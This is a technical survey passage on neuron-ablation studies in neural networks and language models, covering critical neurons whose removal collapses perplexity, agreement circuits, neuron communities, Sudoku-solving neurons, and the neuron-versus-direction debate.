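In 2022, Hobson instead chose which units to remove by how much their activations varied. A small network learned to classify points arranged in a spiral, and Hobson mapped its classifications across the plane. Removing a random half of the units in both intermediate layers often left large regions of the map wrong, but removing the units whose activations had the smallest standard deviation left a map that looked identical to the original.

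Hobson used mean ablation, which gives a constant unit zero importance. If later layers can magnify a change in a unit's output by at most a factor of $K$, removing a unit with standard deviation $s$ raises the average loss by at most $Ks$. With $K = 5$ and $s = 0.01$, the loss rises by at most 0.05.

A unit's standard deviation only limits how much the unit can matter. A unit with a large one may still be useless if later layers ignore it. The spread of activation was also a poor guide to importance in Gutknecht and colleagues' digit classifiers. Hobson judged the result by eye, and a map can look unchanged while the loss shifts slightly.

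Hobson then removed the same low-variance units before training instead of after. The resulting map was similar but not identical to the original, and the remaining weights were clearly correlated with those of the full network. This suggests that the removed units had contributed little during training, and that many of the others took on similar roles without them.

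## What removal experiments show in language models

Removing one randomly chosen neuron from a language model usually changes almost nothing, so the experiments of 2025 and 2026 looked for small sets of neurons with large effects. Some found a handful of neurons whose removal stops a model from producing any sensible text. Others found groups that affect one narrow behaviour, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Gradients helped find the specialised groups but were poor at identifying the neurons a model needs to produce sensible text at all.

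### Three neurons can be enough to break a model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they added random noise 100 times to the numbers representing the tokens in a 30-token Wikipedia passage. They ranked neurons by how much the noise changed their activations on average. Then, starting with the highest-ranked neuron, they set one more neuron to zero at a time until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold.

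This took between three and 45 neurons, and three were enough in six of the models. Here are some of the results on a larger collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
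| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

After the removal, three of the largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B produced a row of backslashes.

As a control, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random neurons from the same three models, and perplexity rose only gradually. Removing 1,000 neurons chosen by activation size, or by gradient size alone, also did far less damage than removing the three or seven chosen with the noise test.

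The study uses the word "neuron" more broadly than usual. Most of its critical neurons are outputs of the down projection, the last step of the MLP. Each output is a weighted sum of thousands of the layer's hidden neurons and is added to the residual stream. Zeroing the top-ranked units inside the MLP did much less damage than zeroing these outputs. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing ten units inside the MLP raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6, and removing 1,000 raised it to 307.

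Removing only some of the critical neurons does little harm. Qin and colleagues tried every combination of the four in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Removing the four one at a time raises it by a total of 0.09, but removing them all together raises it by 11.4, so leave-one-out scores capture almost none of the damage.

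Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for critical neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models with about 7 billion parameters that describe images in words. They scored each neuron by averaging

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|^{\alpha} \cdot |a|$$

over a set of photographs, where $a$ is the neuron's activation. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the absolute value of activation times gradient. With $\alpha = 0$, the gradient drops out and only the size of the activation counts. They used 1 for InstructBLIP and 0 for LLaVA.

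In LLaVA, zeroing four outputs of the down projection raised perplexity from about 2 or 3 to more than 10,000 for all ten kinds of object in the photographs. Zeroing five ordinary neurons inside the MLP did nearly as much damage. InstructBLIP collapsed only after at least 1,000 units were removed. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect in both models.

Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust, but the two models also had different neuron rankings. Gradient rankings missed the critical neurons in Qin and colleagues' comparison, so InstructBLIP may also contain a few critical neurons that its ranking placed too low.

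LLaVA's vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model, was much harder to break. Lu and colleagues had to remove 17% to 30% of its neurons before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then perplexity rose at most fourfold.

### Do these neurons carry knowledge?

Qin and colleagues argue that the model collapses because it loses semantic information. Another possibility is that the critical neurons keep the other activations within a range that later layers can use.

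Removing one large number could change all the others through normalisation. Many language models divide the residual stream by its root mean square before each layer. Suppose the stream has 4,096 numbers, of which one is 1,000 and the rest are about 1. The root mean square is 15.7, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary numbers to about 0.06. If we set the large number to zero, the root mean square falls to 1, and the next layer receives ordinary numbers nearly 16 times larger than before. If we change the large number to −1,000 instead, the root mean square stays the same, so the ordinary numbers do not change.

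The two explanations therefore make different predictions about reversing the sign of the critical neurons. If a neuron's activation carries a message, reversing it should do at least as much harm as deleting it. If only its size matters, reversing it should do much less. Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons' activations by various factors and measured perplexity:

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
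|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 (removed) | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 (reversed) | 25.8 | 126 |

Reversing the sign of these activations did far less harm than removing them, which suggests that their size matters most. Their sign must matter somewhat too, since reversing it made perplexity about five times higher in one model and 16 times higher in the other.

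The table also shows why a gradient would miss these neurons. Shrinking their activations by a fifth slightly improves both models, so the gradient at the intact network does not predict the collapse between 0.5 and 0.3.

The size of the collapse is further evidence against a simple loss of knowledge. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Llama-3.3-70B without its seven critical neurons has a perplexity 30 times higher, so it must be assigning high probabilities to wrong tokens. In Li and Janson's terms, much of the damage is spoofing, in which the zero values themselves mislead the rest of the network, rather than deletion.

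Qin and colleagues offer some evidence to the contrary. The collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors but not a shift in the range of activations. It also persisted when they removed normalisation from one layer at a time, but the other normalisation steps stayed in place. In one model, they found the same three critical neurons with 16 different inputs, including texts in several languages. This fits better with neurons that regulate the scale of the activations than with neurons that carry particular knowledge.

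A more direct test would hold the critical neurons at their usual values instead of zero. If the model still worked, the neurons could not have been carrying essential information about the particular text.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues studied a much narrower behavior in Llama-3.1-8B, the choice between singular and plural verbs. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Some have a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does", not "do".

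They ranked neurons on 300 pairs, kept the top $k$, held all the others at their mean activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that every unit is held at its mean. A score of 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. For the second test, completeness, they removed the circuit, kept everything else, and applied the same formula. This score should be close to 0. If the rest of the model contained backup neurons that could take over, it would be much higher.

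The circuit of roughly 100 neurons mentioned earlier was enough to control the choice of verb, but nearly perfect scores on both tests required about 200. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. They got the best results with relevance patching, which multiplies the change in each activation by a gradient, as attribution patching does, but treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants when computing that gradient. Relevance patching needs one backward pass, while the averaged gradients they compared it with needed ten.

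Arora and colleagues also used the same ranking to find neurons involved in two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. They picked out groups of neurons associated with each step and multiplied their activations by factors between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of the 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

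### Six neurons for the word after "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* looks for groups of neurons without first choosing a behaviour to study. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text and scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next word. For each text they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict.

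One group consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the word "an". The researchers tested the group on 8,000 texts ending in "an" and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, to measure how much the next-word probabilities changed. In the first three tests below, they left on four other neurons in the same layers because these neurons rank highly on a large share of all texts.

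| Neurons set to zero | Median divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All MLP neurons in the six layers, except the four | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All MLP neurons in the six layers, except the six and the four | 0.053 | 0.08 |
| Six random neurons | Close to 0 | – |

The first row shows that the group is necessary, and the third shows that it is nearly sufficient. The second row is a check on the third, because if the model could do without those six layers' MLPs, keeping any six neurons would look sufficient. The model could lose almost all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers and still choose much the same word. But the attention layers and the MLPs in the other 26 layers were still running, so the six neurons were not doing the task alone.

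The researchers then tried all 64 subsets of the group on 100 texts, with the other MLP neurons in those layers removed, again apart from the four:

| Neurons kept from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the strongest, in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| The strongest and one in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The strongest neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, yet removing it while the other five remain makes almost no difference. Removing it and the layer 5 neuron raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third, in layer 12, raises it to 2.20. Leave-one-out importance would therefore be close to zero for all six neurons, although the group as a whole matters a great deal.

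Some groups have less redundancy. In a group that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

On new texts, the researchers found a group of at most 128 neurons that could account for at least one layer's contribution in 10.3% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may rely on larger sets of neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant group. The method examines only the last position in each text, so it can't find neurons that contribute at earlier positions.

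### A neuron for each square of a Sudoku

The clearest case of single neurons with separate functions comes from a small transformer trained on Sudoku rather than ordinary text. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer model on step-by-step solutions, and it completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They searched the last MLP layer for neurons that become active when only one digit can legally go in a particular square, and found 91, with one or two for each of the 81 squares.

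One experiment used 1,000 positions in which two squares each had only one possible digit, so the model had two good moves. When the neurons for its preferred square were held at their mean activations, the logit for that move fell by 11.4, enough to reduce its odds about 90,000-fold, and its probability fell by 0.59. The removal hardly affected the model's score for the other good move, whose logit rose by only 0.66. That move's probability must have risen much more than this suggests, because the preferred move no longer competed with it.

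Each of these neurons raises the scores of all nine digits in a square about equally, which makes the model fill in that square next. The neurons don't determine which digit is correct. In 98.8% of cases, the earlier layers had already ranked the correct digit first for that square.

Two features of this model make it easier for a single neuron to matter. The neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate when one is removed. Kniazev and Fijalkow also trained the model without dropout, so training did not encourage several neurons to do the same job.

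### Would any ranking have found something?

In a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will have unusually large effects even if the model has no specialised groups. If 250,000 neurons had effects on a score that added up and followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the 100 neurons with the largest positive effects would together contribute about 3.6 to the score. A random set of 100 would typically contribute about 0.1 in either direction. The top 100 would therefore look 36 times as important as a random set, even though they are not a specialised group.

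Checking that the chosen neurons have a larger effect than random ones is therefore a weak test. Remeasuring on new data corrects for noise, but the effects in the imaginary model are real, so they would persist.

Generally useful neurons are also easy to mistake for specialised ones. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, identified neurons in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 that were active on medical papers. Zeroing the top 1% of them reduced performance on medical tests by 20% on average, and zeroing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%. Tanwar and colleagues reasonably conclude that these neurons are useful for medical tasks, but many of them may be just as useful for any other text. Showing that they specialise in medicine would require comparing these drops with those on non-medical tests.

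*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* includes a stronger control that shuffles neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffle changes which neurons are grouped together but preserves the size of each group, the layers it covers and how often each neuron appears. In a run on a million texts, the shuffled groups passed the tests on 2.9% of new texts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. Influential neurons and many chances to pass can therefore explain some of the real groups' successes, but most depend on which neurons are grouped together.

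The same run compared several ways of ranking neurons. Groups built from activation times gradient covered 9.9% of texts, those built from the gradient alone covered 6.3%, and those built from activation size covered only 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. The gradient was therefore clearly useful for finding specialised neurons, even though it misses the neurons whose removal makes a whole model collapse.

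Another way to check a ranking of neurons by gradient score is to see whether a different method finds the same neurons. Earlier researchers had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition, without using this ranking. The 40 neurons with the highest gradient scores on addition problems included 17 of those 28. A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would probably include none.

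Another answer is to choose neurons without looking at their effects. Kniazev and Fijalkow chose theirs by when they were active and predicted which move removing them would affect and which it would not, a result that sorting by effect size could not have produced.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, chose neurons by comparing models. They ran two separately trained models on the same data and looked for pairs of neurons, one from each model, that were each other's closest match in activity. They call these Rosetta neurons. The number of pairs grew steadily with network size in trained networks, but untrained networks had few pairs and showed no such steady growth. Removing the Rosetta neurons from a trained model sharply reduced its performance. The neurons were not chosen for their effect on performance, so the drop can't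 be a result of sorting by importance. But the result applies to the whole population and is only weak evidence about whether any one Rosetta neuron is necessary.

### Neurons or directions?

Even well-controlled removals don't establish whether a neuron is the right unit to remove. In a rival view, a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many neurons. Suppose two neurons represent "plural" as (1, 1) and "question" as (1, −1). Zeroing the first neuron when the input is plural leaves (0, 1), which is half of "plural" minus half of "question". The removal weakens "plural" and creates a false signal about "question", although both features are spread across the two neurons.

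A sparse autoencoder is trained to find such directions and give each one its own unit. If agreement depended on a few directions spread over many neurons, a circuit of autoencoder features should need far fewer units than a circuit of neurons. Arora and colleagues compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B. When they ranked units by averaged slopes, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger. When they used relevance patching instead, the gap closed, so part of the autoencoder's apparent advantage had come from the ranking method.

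An autoencoder also reproduces the original activations imperfectly, which introduces an error that circuits of neurons don't have. In the comparison, autoencoder circuits could include this error as an extra unit, even though nobody can say what that unit means.

The result depends on which part of the network is tested. The MLP's activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which makes individual neurons special in a way that other combinations of activations are not. The down projection then mixes the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that this mixing is why circuits built from the down projection's outputs were so much larger than circuits of hidden neurons. Earlier comparisons had used those outputs, which made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features. In image classifiers, too, single units carried more class-specific information than random directions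 did.

The comparison doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because two hundred neurons could control agreement while also taking part in many other tasks. The comparison also uses only one set of autoencoders and one grammatical task, and a better set of directions might need fewer units.

A model can also use both directions and dedicated neurons. In the Sudoku transformer, Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the middle layers use directions in the residual stream to represent whether each digit is already present in each row, column and box. When they edited three of these directions in the middle layers to make a digit seem already present, the model's top move changed in at least 99% of cases. The last layer then uses dedicated neurons to choose the square.

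Dravid and colleagues propose that such mixtures arise because a model has more features to represent than neurons, so the most useful features each get their own neuron and the rest share. If so, features with their own neuron should be easier to match between models, and Rosetta neurons should therefore respond to more specific things. The activation of one Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B was enough to pick out JavaScript functions almost perfectly from a collection in several programming languages.

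In both language and vision models, the number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. If the explanation is right, larger models have more neurons with a clear function, but a growing majority of their neurons take part in many features at once.
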